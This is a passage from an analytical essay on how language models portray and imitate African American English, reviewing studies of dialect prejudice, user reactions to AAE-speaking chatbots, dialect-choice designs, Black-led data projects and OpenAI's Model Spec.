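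The gap between open praise and hidden prejudice also doesn't appear in every study. *Aligning to What?* (2025) applied the matched-guise test to another set of models and found negative associations with African Americans even when the prompt named them. Kondapally and colleagues found that telling a model which of two tweets was in AAE often made its ratings more lopsided, particularly when it was given both together. Naming the dialect had a similar effect in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025). Post-training may have taught models to be careful about the words "Black" and "African American" but not about the name of a dialect. If so, a user who asks for "AAVE", another name for the dialect, benefits less from that training than one who asks about Black people.

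Praise can also carry a stereotype. "Musical" appears on both the 1933 list and GPT-3.5's flattering list. The models Hofmann tested linked AAE most strongly to jobs such as singer, musician and comedian, and least to jobs such as professor and economist. A model trained to be complimentary can repeat an old stereotype in a kinder tone, and GPT-4o-mini's cheerful stories of escape through basketball read roughly that way.

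Post-training is a less likely cause of the missing grammar. Mire and colleagues found that reward models give artificial AAE lower scores, but Kou and colleagues showed that an open model hardly used the dialect even before post-training.

### What a persona prompt calls up

A persona prompt such as "an African American man from Detroit" fits hundreds of thousands of people. The model fills in the rest with whatever tended to follow such descriptions in its training text. American writers seldom mention a dentist's race unless it matters to the story, so text that says "African American" is more likely than text about Black people in general to be about discrimination, crime, poverty, sport or civil rights.

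The way a model generates text may make its portrayals even less varied than its training text. Suppose that three in ten accounts of a Black childhood in that text mention an absent father. A model that reproduced the variety of its sources would mention an absent father in three stories out of ten, but one that favoured the most likely version of each detail could put the same few details in nearly every story. The result would be a caricature, even if each detail were accurate and common enough in real life.

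There is some evidence of this narrowing. Dunlap and McCoy varied the gender and home city of their imaginary interviewees to match the real ones in CORAAL, but the stories still repeated the same plots and phrases. The continuations that De Timmerman and colleagues collected were also fairly uniform, especially those from Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning. Neither study included White speakers for comparison, so neither can show that models make Black characters less varied than others.

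Törnberg's experiment with names did compare groups, using biographies that were identical except for the name. The models rated people with Asian names as more intelligent but less confident than people with White names, and people with Black names as more aggressive and less warm. Most of these differences were only one to four percentage points, but they could add up when a model is prompted to create a persona, because it then invents nearly the whole life story instead of judging a finished biography.

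This also suggests why a persona can sound more stereotyped than a chatbot answering a Black user. The model can follow the user's own words and concerns when it answers her, but it starts a persona from a label.

### Whether chatbots are repeating old films

Critics often say that a chatbot's Black characters sound like those in film and television, and developers have trained models on screen dialogue. Reisner reported in *There's No Longer Any Doubt That Hollywood Writing Is Powering AI* (The Atlantic, November 2024) that one data set held dialogue from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes. Apple, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce and Bloomberg had used it. According to The A.V. Club's *AI is training itself on Hollywood's subtitles more than its scripts*, the data set includes every Best Picture nominee from 1950 to 2016. eWeek's *Training AI with 139,000 Scripts* lists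 *The Wire*, a crime drama with many Black characters, among the series in the data set.

Despite that headline, the data set contains subtitles, which leave out most of a script's information about its characters. Subtitle files rarely name the speaker and almost never give the speaker's race. A model could learn from them that "girl" often comes before blunt advice, but it would need reviews, plot summaries or fan pages to learn that the speaker was the heroine's Black friend. The set also includes nonfiction. Nieman Lab's *Thousands of documentaries are fueling AI models* (2025) found work by Ava DuVernay and Ken Burns in it, along with episodes of the news series *Frontline*. Because transcribed conversation is so scarce online, these files may supply some of the most natural AAE in a model's training data.

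The resemblance between generated characters and the stock characters of American film and radio is partial.

| Stock character | Similar material from models | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Clown | "Lazy", "ignorant" and "stupid" for AAE speakers | The public gave the same adjectives in 1933 |
| Hustler | "Suspicious" and "shady" | Crime reporting could have taught the same association |
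| Sassy friend | "Loud" and "rude", and Liv's "spill the tea" | The slang is common on social media |
| Mammy | Devoted, hard-working mothers in the life stories | They look after their own children, not a White family |

The plots that Dunlap and McCoy found most often, with gangs on the corner and basketball as the way out, match none of the four. They are closer to the urban dramas and sports films of the 1990s, but they also resemble athletes' memoirs, charity appeals and newspaper profiles. These similarities don't show which of these sources the plots came from, because filmmakers, journalists and the public drew on the same stereotypes and on one another.

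Liv's claim that its makers modelled it on a character from *Modern Family* doesn't help show where the stereotypes come from either, because it is no more reliable than Liv's other claims about its makers.

The claim that chatbots repeat old television is plausible but unproven. Neither the reporting on subtitles nor the studies by Deas, Hofmann and Dunlap traced any generated line or trait to a film or programme. Hofmann's team suggested web parodies of the Ebonics debate as one source of the prejudice but didn't test this. Deas's team examined only the parts of The Pile and RedPajama without copyright restrictions, and looked for song lyrics, not screen dialogue.

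A training experiment could test whether film and television are a source of the stereotypes. Researchers would train several copies of a small model on an open collection such as Dolma with subtitles and scripts added, and several more on the same collection with those files replaced by an equal amount of other conversation. They would also need to remove plot summaries and fan pages, since the models could learn the stereotypes from those. After the same post-training, both sets of models would write thousands of life stories for Black and White characters. AAE speakers who didn't know which model had written which story would count traits chosen in advance, such as the sassy aside, the absent father and the escape through sport. If those traits were rarer for Black characters in stories from the models trained without screen text, film and television would be a cause. If they were equally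 common in both sets, the models could evidently learn the same stereotypes elsewhere.

Data attribution is a simpler but less certain test. It estimates how much each training document contributed to a particular output, so a researcher could take one of the basketball stories and look for the documents that made it more likely. An even simpler check would be to search subtitle files for runs of the generated dialogue, using the tool with which Deas and colleagues matched web pages to lyrics. A long, unusual match would be good evidence of copying, but a short one like "you know what I'm sayin'" would not, because people also say it off screen.

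## How speakers react when a chatbot uses their dialect

In two experiments from 2025, AAE speakers judged chatbots that used their dialect. Written AAE did worse than standard English in both. Participants in the larger experiment also explained their choice, and few of their reasons amounted to an accusation of blackface.

### Hard questions about short videos

For *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah and colleagues recruited 498 Black Americans who said they often used AAE and 487 LGBTQ+ Americans who said they often used queer slang. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each watched two clips of under a minute, one of people passing basketballs and one of a card trick, and then had to answer ten hard questions about each clip, such as "What color watch was the woman wearing?"

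For one clip, an assistant called Agent Red offered suggestions in Standard American English. For the other, Agent Blue offered them in AAE or queer slang, depending on the group. Participants saw only the start of each suggestion, such as "Of course, I think it's..." or "Fa sho, I feel like it's...", so they had little to judge by except how the agent talked. They then chose whether to use the agent's response or work out the answer themselves. The researchers told them they would gain points for accepting right answers and lose points for accepting wrong ones, but didn't actually keep score.

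GPT-4 produced the AAE phrases by translating standard ones with the help of tweets and CORAAL interviews. The researchers kept a phrase if at least four out of five judges, who could be of any background, picked AAE from a list of dialects as the closest match. This tests whether a phrase is recognisable as AAE, so a caricature could also pass. Half of the ten phrases that passed began with "Fa sho". Another was "Yo, I'm kinda sure it be", which seems to use habitual "be" for a single fact about one video.

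Some translations also sounded less certain or less helpful than the originals. "I'm fairly certain it's" became "kinda certain it's", and "I'd be happy to help you with that" became "I'm wit it". A participant could have rejected the AAE suggestion for that reason rather than because of the dialect.

### Small differences, but a clear preference

The main results come from the 399 AAE speakers and 406 queer slang speakers who said that Agent Blue "definitely" used the variety in question and Agent Red did "not at all". The effect sizes in the table (*d*) are differences between two averages, measured in standard deviations, which show how widely people's scores vary.

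| Measure | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard suggestions accepted | 72.0% | 71.2% |
| AAE or slang suggestions accepted | 68.4% | 68.7% |
| Trust | Higher for standard (d = 0.19) | No clear difference |
| Satisfaction | Higher for standard (d = 0.20) | No clear difference |
| Frustration | Lower for standard (d = 0.21) | Lower for standard (d = 0.25) |
| Social presence | No clear difference | Higher for slang (d = 0.23) |
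| Preferred the standard agent | 70% | 50% |

AAE speakers accepted an average of 7.2 of the standard agent's ten suggestions and 6.8 of the AAE agent's, a *d* of 0.12. The standard deviation was about three suggestions, so a participant's general willingness to take advice mattered far more than which agent gave it. Using the dialect led to roughly one fewer accepted suggestion in every 28 questions.

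It isn't clear that this harmed anyone. Participants couldn't see the answers, so they couldn't tell which agent to believe, and people are better off relying less on a chatbot that is often wrong.

The differences in trust, satisfaction and frustration were also about the size researchers usually call small. If someone picked one trust rating of each agent at random, the standard agent's would be higher about 55 times out of 100, where 50 would mean no difference.

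The preference was much clearer. Of the 399 AAE speakers, 279 chose the standard agent and 120 chose the one that used AAE. Basoah and colleagues give this an effect size of 0.44, which isn't directly comparable with the 0.19 for trust because it measures how far the vote was from an even split. A forced choice also counts a slight preference as much as a strong one, so the result is good evidence that most AAE speakers would pick standard English for a task like this one, but not that they much minded the alternative. The agent that AAE speakers said they preferred had only 73% of its suggestions accepted, compared with 67% for the other.

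Excluding a fifth of the AAE speakers may have affected these figures in either direction. Some of those excluded may have barely noticed a difference between the agents, so including them would have shrunk the gaps. Others may have thought the imitation too poor to count as definitely AAE, and they might have judged it more harshly than the speakers who were included.

### Why queer slang did better

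Queer slang speakers split almost evenly, with 205 choosing the standard agent and 201 the slang one. They rated the slang agent higher for social presence, which includes warmth and sociability, but also found it more frustrating. The study's abstract states that both groups relied more on the standard agent, but for queer slang speakers the difference was 2.5 percentage points and could be due to chance. The difference for AAE speakers was not much larger, at 3.5 points, so although the two groups clearly differed in which agent they preferred, they may not have differed in how much they relied on each.

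Basoah and colleagues suggest that the difference in preference comes from how people learn the two varieties. Many AAE speakers grow up speaking the dialect with their families, while most queer people pick up queer slang later in life. Imitating the way someone's family talks may well feel more intrusive than imitating slang they learned from friends or television.

The wording of the suggestions is another possible explanation. In the queer slang version, the researchers changed only the greeting, as in "Hi henny, I'm fairly certain it's", so that agent sounded just as certain as the standard one. Several of its greetings were also flattering, such as "Work it, diva!", and one participant wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" The standard agent gave some compliments too, but they were plainer, such as "Well done". Queer slang also draws heavily on drag shows, so a theatrical version of it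 may seem less false than one of AAE.

The two varieties overlap, which complicates the comparison. The researchers generated the queer slang by having GPT-4 speak as celebrities including RuPaul and T.S. Madison, who are both Black, so the queer slang agent partly imitated Black performers. One participant in that group objected to a chatbot using slang with Black and queer roots when it "can't fully understand the implications and history of what it's saying". The researchers didn't let anyone take both versions of the experiment, so they couldn't find out how Black queer people would have compared the two.

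### Five kinds of objection

All 985 participants also explained their choice of agent in their own words, and the researchers sorted the comments by type. The objections to Agent Blue fall into five kinds.

| Objection | From a participant's comment | Nearest heading | AAE speakers (of 498) | Queer slang speakers (of 487) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mockery | "making a mockery" | Disrespectful | 7 | 26 |
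| Wrong speaker | "I'm not speaking with an actual Black person" | None of its own | Not counted | Not counted |
| Bad imitation | "don't talk like that constantly" | Unnatural, or exaggerated usage | 17 | 34 |
| Wrong setting | "there's a time and a place to use it" | Context | 3 | 14 |
| Improper English | "don't know how to speak proper English" | Improper | 8 | None |

The counts are approximate because a comment could come under several headings and the headings differed between the two groups. "Disrespectful", for example, covers both mockery and some complaints about who was speaking.

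People who complained of mockery heard contempt or a joke at their expense. One AAE speaker accepted that some Black people do talk like Agent Blue, "but here it feels insulting". Another 13 comments from AAE speakers were classed as "unserious", meaning that the person took the agent for a prank. Some of these people may have felt mocked, while others may only have found the agent silly.

The objection to who is using the dialect would remain even if the imitation were perfect. One AAE speaker disliked the idea of AI using the dialect, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black". The researchers had not said who built the agents, so this participant was objecting to a possibility. The complaint closely matches Jackson's definition of digital blackface, which covers accurate impersonations too.

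A bad imitation is blackface under the other common definition, which requires exaggeration and stereotype. Two participants described this kind of caricature. One said that even people who use queer slang don't use it constantly, and the other thought Agent Blue sounded "like a straight person attempting to write a gay person speaking". But a phrase can also be unnatural without caricaturing anyone. It is hard to imagine any speaker saying "I'm glad you askin me this, Ima lean on it's", or the standard version, "I'm glad you've asked me this question, I would lean it's".

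Some speakers objected to dialect because of the setting, which is different from calling it blackface. One AAE speaker wanted Agent Red for professional purposes but thought either agent was fine for casual ones. A few people in the queer slang group didn't want any machine to sound human, an objection that would also apply to a chatty assistant using standard English. Speakers of other dialects have raised the setting too. In tests by Oh and colleagues, speakers of six varieties of English other than AAE preferred the reply with toned-down dialect in 53% to 99% of pairs, depending on the variety, and some said the fuller version was too informal for an assistant.

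The last objection is nearly the opposite of the blackface charge. One participant wrote that Agent Red "sounds like an intelligent being", while Agent Blue couldn't speak properly. This participant was looking down on the dialect itself, whereas a critic such as Karen Attiah thinks that Black speech deserves better than a chatbot's imitation. Despite their opposite views of the dialect, both would count towards the 70% who preferred standard English.

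At most 37 AAE speakers, or about 7%, made comments classed as "disrespectful", "unnatural" or "unserious". That is a generous count of those who made something like the blackface charge, and only 1.4% came under "disrespectful". However, the researchers asked participants which agent they preferred and why, not whether either had offended them, and a direct question would probably have drawn more complaints. The low figure fits the ratings Sandoval and colleagues collected, in which Black Americans mostly did not find generated AAE mocking.

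More AAE speakers wrote that Agent Blue's speech felt familiar or relatable. The researchers labeled 44 comments (8.8%) "resonates", including one from someone who had never seen an AI use the dialect and felt closer to it. Another wrote, "Her answers felt more like me talking."

Queer slang speakers were more likely than AAE speakers to call their agent disrespectful (5.3%), but they were no more likely to prefer the standard English one. Half of them preferred the slang agent or had no preference, and 32% of their comments expressed enjoyment.

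Basoah and colleagues conclude that AAE speakers preferred standard English mainly because the model couldn't use AAE naturally or respectfully. But AAE speakers made 78 comments about how clear the standard English agent was and 58 about its formal or professional tone, compared with 17 about unnatural AAE and 7 about disrespect, which suggests that the standard agent's own appeal mattered more. A better imitation might therefore have won over fewer people than the researchers imply.

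### From opening phrases to whole conversations

The experiment tested a narrow situation. Participants didn't converse with either agent or see a complete answer from one, and they were counting basketball passes, a task for which most people wouldn't want a chatbot's company. They might have reacted differently to a chatbot that helped them write a toast or listened to them complain about work. About 70% of this online panel had or were studying for at least a bachelor's degree, and nearly 80% used chatbots every week. Older AAE speakers with less schooling, or people who seldom use chatbots, could feel differently.

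Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025), in *Finding A Voice*, used 100 whole conversations of ten turns each, written by a language model. There were 20 each from customer service, shopping, healthcare, education and friendship. Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each rewrote the chatbot's turns as the speech of a middle-aged woman, keeping the content the same, in three strengths of AAE. The light version was meant to stay close to standard English, the medium version to mix AAE with standard English, and the heavy version to be hard to follow for anyone unfamiliar with AAE.

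Twelve university students who spoke AAE rated the written conversations and could compare them with the Standard English originals. They used five-point scales to say whether they found the chatbot trustworthy, caring or offensive, whether it would understand them, and whether they would feel comfortable talking to it. They also judged whether it seemed similar to them and whether they wanted a chatbot in that job to talk that way. Standard English scored better on every measure, even against the light dialect.

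The tutoring examples suggest why. In the original, the chatbot advises a student struggling with word problems to read each one carefully and underline the important information. GPT-4o's light version changes this to reading it "real careful" and marking "the key info". Llama's heavy version begins, "Fust t'ing, take yo' time 'n' read da problem real good". In standard spelling, that sentence has no distinctively AAE grammar, and "t'ing" is more typical of the Caribbean. Pronunciation changes like these were the models' most common change, averaging more than three per turn in the heavy versions, while changes of vocabulary or meaning were the rarest. Claude came closest to a balance, with nearly two changes to sentence structure per turn in its medium and heavy versions.

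The character may also have put the raters off. In one conversation, a woman asks a motel receptionist to help find her husband's booking, and the rewritten chatbot replies, "Baby girl, lemme run through these bookings one mo' time." Claude's light version of the tutor calls the student "Baby" too. The models had been instructed not to overuse words such as "honey", "sugar" and "chile", which suggests that earlier attempts were full of them. A middle-aged Black woman who calls strangers "honey" and "chile" is close to the mammy stereotype of film and radio. Most speakers of the dialect don't call customers "baby girl", so raters who disliked the character weren't necessarily rejecting the dialect.

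### When the chatbot has a voice

For the second half of their study, Finch and colleagues turned the best-rated written dialect into speech. They gave a voice-cloning program a short clip of a Black woman from one of the CORAAL interviews. Eight AAE-speaking students then compared the cloned voice with a standard American one. The cloned voice spoke standard English in one version and light, medium or heavy AAE in the others.

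This time the chatbots that sounded Black did better. Finch and colleagues conclude that AAE speakers favour a spoken chatbot with a Black voice and subtle features of the dialect. But the best-rated version combined the Black voice with standard grammar, so the accent seems to have mattered more than the AAE wording.

This may be partly because writing can show an accent only by changing the spelling. A reader who sees "fo'" instead of "for" may wonder whether the writer thinks the speaker is ignorant, while a listener just hears how the word sounds. The voice also came from a real speaker, whereas the wording was generated by a model to imitate one.

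These listeners liked the synthetic Black voice, even though it comes closer to taking on a Black persona than a written "fa sho" does. That counts against the view that the main offence is a machine presenting itself as Black. But eight students are far too few to show how AAE speakers in general would react, and they heard recordings instead of talking to the chatbot. They were also judging how the voice sounded, and might have judged it differently if they had considered how the researchers obtained it.

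Neither experiment tested a chatbot that replies in AAE to someone who writes or speaks in AAE, which is the situation that matters most to the case for inclusion. Basoah and colleagues wrote all their questions in standard English. In the conversations that Finch and colleagues used, the customer, patient or student always spoke standard English, and in the spoken versions had a standard American voice. So the raters were judging a chatbot that used AAE with someone who had not used it. Linguists who study accommodation would not expect people to respond well to that, whatever the dialect. A chatbot that picked up a user's grammar after several messages might do better, or the user might see it as making an unwelcome guess about who they were.

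### Free choice or learned stigma

Basoah and colleagues are cautious about treating these results as a decision by AAE speakers that chatbots should stay as they are. They point out that people are used to software that speaks only standard English, and that American society treats standard English as a mark of competence. Some AAE speakers may prefer the standard agent because they have absorbed that view and think less of their own dialect.

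But people can also reserve a way of speaking for those close to them without being ashamed of it. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) surveyed 42 multilingual students, most of them from Curaçao and Aruba. They most often preferred Papiamentu, the islands' creole, with family and friends, Dutch at university, and English with AI. AAE speakers who code-switch may likewise speak to a chatbot as they would at a bank or an office. The parallel isn't perfect, because chatbots probably work better in English than in Papiamentu, and because Dutch rule gave the islanders their own reasons to rank one language above another.

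The participants' comments fit either explanation. Only eight AAE speakers described the dialect as improper, but stigma could also explain words such as "professional" and "reliable". The comments grouped under clarity even included remarks that Agent Red seemed more educated. Everyone in the AAE group had said they could confidently understand the dialect, so those who found standard English easier to follow probably had no trouble understanding AAE in general. They may have been reacting to the clumsy phrases, been used to reading standard English on a screen, or associated standard English with clear thinking.

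Research on voices gives some support to the stigma explanation. *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning* (Ravi, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which listeners judged speakers with Black accents to be less competent but friendlier and funnier. If AAE speakers share those associations, they would want a chatbot to sound like them when it acts as a friend but not when it gives advice. They would want the same if they just kept the dialect for friends, so a better experiment would test cases where the two explanations predict different preferences.

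The most useful change to the experiment would be to separate dialect from formality. Agent Red used stiff phrases like "Good day, I would answer it's", while Agent Blue said "A'ight, I'd say it's", so some participants may have been choosing formal over casual speech. A new experiment could add an agent that used casual standard English, such as "Sure thing, I'd guess it's", and one that used formal AAE, as in a sermon or public speech. If participants preferred both formal agents to the casual ones, the setting would explain most of their choice. If they ranked formal AAE below casual standard English even for a serious task, stigma would be a more likely cause.

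Researchers could also play AAE speakers the same recorded advice in AAE and standard English, telling half of them that it came from a person and the other half that it came from a chatbot. If both groups rated the AAE version lower, they would be judging the dialect, whereas a lower rating only from the chatbot group would suggest that they objected to a chatbot using it. It would also help to ask participants beforehand whether they considered AAE bad English. If those who firmly said no preferred standard English just as strongly as the others, the preference would be hard to blame on conscious contempt, although people don't always admit to such attitudes or know that they have them.

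Finch and colleagues suggest that preferences might change as people got used to chatbots that speak AAE. A trial could test this by giving some AAE speakers a dialect-matching assistant for several months and others a standard one, then letting everyone choose. If those who had used the AAE assistant were much more likely to want it, the preference for standard English would be partly habit. The result would be weaker evidence about stigma, because familiarity also makes people like things that carry no stigma, such as songs.

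Even good answers from all these experiments would leave part of the question open. AAE speakers might think highly of their dialect and want standard English from chatbots only because it suits formal occasions. But the idea that AAE doesn't suit them grew out of contempt for the dialect, in schools that marked it wrong and among employers who turned its speakers away. A person can follow that convention without feeling the contempt, much as people wear ties to interviews without thinking less of those who don't.

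Evidence of stigma would give developers reason to make sure that chatbots understand AAE and don't correct it, and not to assume that users' current preferences are permanent. It wouldn't justify ignoring what users ask for. A woman whose teachers taught her to keep AAE out of anything official may now prefer to do so, and a chatbot that insisted on using AAE for her own good would overrule her much as her teachers did.

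## Whether it matters who builds the chatbot and who chooses the dialect

Sandoval and colleagues asked Black Americans who should decide which English a chatbot uses. Besides collecting ratings of generated dialect, they surveyed 104 people from Prolific who were familiar with AAE. For each of seven products that might use the dialect, participants said whether it should always use AAE, always use Standard American English, let the user switch between the two, or detect the user's variety and adapt to it. They could also say they had no preference as long as the product worked.

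| Product | Always standard | User can switch | Detects and adapts | Always AAE | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email autocomplete | 72 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Customer service chatbot | 43 | 22 | 16 | 12 | 11 |
| Educational avatar | 40 | 36 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Professional assistant | 35 | 39 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Personal assistant | 30 | 35 | 21 | 13 | 5 |
| Household assistant | 27 | 32 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
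| Text message autocomplete | 22 | 34 | 34 | 7 | 7 |

Sandoval and colleagues conclude that Black Americans favour choice and autonomy. That slightly overstates support for the switch, because "always standard" was the most popular answer overall, with 269 of the 728 choices to the switch's 219. The gap comes entirely from email, without which "always standard" has 197 choices and the switch 198. But for every product except email and customer service, a majority wanted AAE to be available in some form, whether through the switch, automatic adaptation or constant use.

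Few people wanted AAE all the time, even from a household assistant. The switch also beat automatic detection for every product except text messages, where the two tied. In the experiment with Agent Red and Agent Blue, 70% of AAE speakers preferred the standard agent, but they weren't offered an agent that could switch between the two dialects. Some of that 70% might have chosen one.

Participants' answers differed most between email and text messages, although in both the software finishes something the user has started writing. This suggests that many people want such a tool to use their own dialect in texts but not in emails. They may have pictured a text to a cousin and an email to a manager. When the survey asked where they liked to use AAE themselves, the most common combination of answers was social gatherings, family gatherings and friends. The next most common combination added work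 and school.

The most common set of benefits that survey participants listed covered cultural representation, personal engagement, better understanding and wider acceptance of the dialect. The most common set of dangers covered bias, misunderstanding and cultural misuse, and some participants also listed privacy.

With 104 participants, a gap of four or five people could easily be chance, so the survey is too small to show whether most people would rather have a tutor that always uses standard English or one with a switch. Nobody tried any of the products. In the customer service question, the chatbot had already greeted the user in AAE, which may have annoyed people who would have accepted the dialect later in a conversation. The average age was 34, and 81 participants had attended at least some college.

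### Four designs

The simplest design is a chatbot that never uses AAE. It suits the people who answered "always standard", and it avoids caricaturing the dialect. Karen Attiah, who would prefer humans to better Black bots, comes closest to supporting it, at least for characters. But such a chatbot couldn't finish a text message in AAE for a user who writes that way, or help a Black screenwriter with AAE dialogue. The ban is also hard to define. Many White southerners say "ain't", and most teenagers know "no cap", so a strict ban would catch a lot of speech that nobody thinks of as impersonation. And if chatbots draft more of what people write, a dialect that none of them will produce could become rarer in print, including in the text that later models learn from.

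A chatbot could instead mirror the user's dialect automatically. This serves people who write in AAE and want replies in it without having to ask. De Timmerman and colleagues favour something like this because they think having to ask unfairly burdens the speaker. They would object to relying on requests even if the resulting dialect were free of stereotypes. As a remedy, they want better training data and post-training.

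Mirroring can also feel like a guess about who the user is, which Attiah resented in Liv. Even if the chatbot is matching only a user's grammar, the user just sees that it has started talking to her differently. The chatbot may also misread the grammar. De Timmerman and colleagues gave models basic instructions to look for verbs missing their "-s", as in "he come". Nearly four in five of the excerpts flagged by GPT-4.1 mini and by Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning had no such verb. Gemini with reasoning did much better. Even a perfect detector would have trouble with a Vietnamese student who writes "my teacher say" because she is still learning English, and she would probably be baffled by a reply in AAE.

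Under the third design, the chatbot uses AAE only when someone requests it. People who think borrowing a dialect is harmless tend to like this design because the user has consented. It serves novelists, AAE speakers who know they can ask, and people who want to mock a colleague. The chatbot doesn't have to guess whether a user wants AAE, but it can respond to a request with a caricature, such as the tweets full of "ain't" that Dunlap and McCoy got from Llama 3 8B.

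A request alone is also not always enough to get good results. Sandoval and colleagues tried several prompts, including one that told the model it would be penalised for errors, before settling on supplying two to five real examples. If an AAE speaker has to do the same to get a natural reply, the burden that De Timmerman and colleagues describe is greater than having to ask once.

The last design is a setting that the user can change at any time. Critics who object to a machine guessing who they are can accept this more easily than mirroring, and defenders get a chatbot that speaks AAE to people who want it. It doesn't satisfy Attiah's preference for humans, and De Timmerman and colleagues could still say that AAE speakers have to look for what speakers of standard English get automatically. A company could reduce that unfairness without singling anyone out by asking every new user to choose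 a dialect, just as cash machines offer every customer a choice of English or Spanish. Many people, however, don't think of themselves as having a dialect to choose.

A single setting for the whole account would not be enough, because the survey suggests that the same person may want AAE in her texts and standard English in her email. The setting would also store a fairly good clue to her race in her account, even if the company didn't mean to collect one. And it would control only when the chatbot uses the dialect, so a user who turned it on could still get "tuh" and "wuz" instead of the dialect she agreed to.

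Anyone could turn the setting on, including people with no connection to AAE. A company has no reliable way to check who grew up with the dialect, and few people would want it to try. So the setting lets each user choose how the chatbot talks to her, but it doesn't let AAE speakers control how other people use their dialect. For that, they would need a say in how companies build these systems.

### Latimer and the Howard recordings

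Some people have tried to give Black communities that say. In 2023 John Pasmore, a Black entrepreneur, introduced the chatbot Latimer, named after the Black inventor Lewis Latimer. The press called it "Black GPT". Sandoval and colleagues cite it as a system whose makers recognised the value of AAE, though its main selling point was knowledge of Black history and culture. Pasmore's company built Latimer on other companies' language models and added a library that includes the archive of the *New York Amsterdam News*, a Black newspaper founded in 1909. When a user asks a question, the software searches the library for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question.

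This can improve an answer about the Harlem Renaissance but does little to improve the dialect, because the underlying model still learned most of its AAE from the same web pages as other models. An archive of newspaper articles, mostly in standard English, would not correct its use of habitual "be". None of the studies that counted dialect features or collected ratings tested Latimer, so its AAE could be better or worse than an ordinary chatbot's.

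Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, worked with Google to address the shortage of recorded AAE. Their project, Elevate Black Voices, collected about 600 hours of recordings from speakers in 32 states, and they announced the results in June 2025. Howard owns the recordings and controls the licences. It planned to share them first with researchers at other historically Black colleges and universities. Google can also use them to improve its own products.

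The main purpose was to help software understand speech, which was a well-documented problem. A 2020 study that Sandoval and colleagues cite found that speech recognition systems from companies including Apple, Amazon and Google had an error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White ones. Those systems are long out of date, but the study shows why someone might want a company to have recordings of AAE so its software can transcribe Black speakers correctly, without wanting the software to imitate them.

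The terms also differ from those on which developers usually get dialect data. The people whose tweets and forum posts ended up in training collections mostly didn't know about it and have nobody to complain to. Howard can refuse a licence or attach conditions, and it has a reputation among Black Americans to protect. But it isn't a representative body for AAE speakers, most of whom have no connection with it. Google also gets a benefit in return for its support that smaller companies don't. Someone whose main complaint is that large companies profit from Black speech could reasonably see the project as a fairer version of the same practice.

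### How much of the charge Black authorship answers

Black authorship best answers the complaint about control and profit. If Black people own the company, make the decisions and earn the money, it is hard to say that outsiders have taken anything. It may also reduce the risk of stock traits, because someone who speaks AAE is likely to notice that "he be turning thirty today" is wrong before customers see it. Noticing such mistakes depends more on knowing the dialect than on race, so a White engineer who grew up with AAE might catch one that a Black colleague who grew up speaking only standard English missed.

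The builder's race doesn't settle whether a chatbot is a caricature. The FYI.AI radio persona came from will.i.am's company, and National News Broadcast still accused it of digital blackface. A Black founder who builds on another company's model has far more freedom than Black minstrel performers had but, like them, starts from a version of Black speech that other people assembled.

Who builds the chatbot matters least to the fear that chatbots will take people's jobs, since a Black-owned radio persona can replace a presenter as easily as any other persona can. A single founder also cannot give permission on behalf of the whole group, at least according to the account of appropriation that treats a group's style as intimate.

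Participants also differ in how much influence they have. Courtney Goffney agreed to be the model for Emma but couldn't veto individual lines. A group of paid AAE speakers who could delay a launch would have more influence than an actress with a licence agreement, even if the company's owners were all White. When judging a product, it is more useful to know who could have stopped it than how many Black people worked on it.

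Black participation could even make one problem worse, because good recordings and expert advice make for a better imitation, which is more useful to people who want to pass as Black. Fake accounts depicting Black women have so far attracted attention partly because some of their AAE was clumsy. A fluent model would make their operators harder to catch. Even recordings meant to train a program to understand AAE can usually help train another to speak it. Finch and colleagues, for example, cloned a voice from an interview recorded for linguists.

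An owner such as Howard could limit this by licensing its recordings for speech recognition but not for voice generation. It could enforce that condition more easily against Google than against an anonymous account holder, who would never see the recordings but might use a product trained on them.

But withholding good data wouldn't end the imitation. Models already produce AAE from whatever is on the web, and the fake accounts found an audience without fluent dialect. Withholding the recordings would mainly preserve the bad imitations, the ones critics call minstrelsy. So the worry is a good reason to control how companies use the recordings, but a weaker reason not to make them. It is strongest for cloned voices and invented Black people, where fluency helps someone deceive, and much weaker for an assistant that finishes a user's own text message.

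### What the companies' rules say

AI companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, which give some idea of who gets to choose the dialect. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a chain of command in the October 2026 edition of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers who build products on its models direct those products within them, and users direct the model's work within whatever limits remain. A developer could therefore ask for a character like Liv, and a user could ask for a toast in AAE, unless a rule from higher in the chain forbade it.

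An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) said that models should be willing to take on accents when asked, but respectfully and without caricature. This fits the design in which a chatbot uses dialect only on request. The rule covered how a model should perform an accent but not who could ask for one, since the model wasn't supposed to ask who the user was. The same document listed protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals, which might lead a cautious company to avoid African American English altogether.

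In October 2026 OpenAI retired much of the Spec's detailed style guidance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None of them mentions dialect, and they can support different designs.

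A new subsection on context covers how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. A model could take that as a reason to mirror a user who writes in AAE. Human agency, which Newsroom America describes as strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves, is a reason to offer a setting that lets users choose the dialect. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms, so a model might write every work email in standard English, which most people in the survey wanted for email.

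Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the new edition broadly similar to the old one. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A useful example on dialect would need to show a difficult case, such as a user who writes five messages in AAE and then asks for a cover letter, or a user who writes in standard English and asks for a "sassy Black friend" to talk to.

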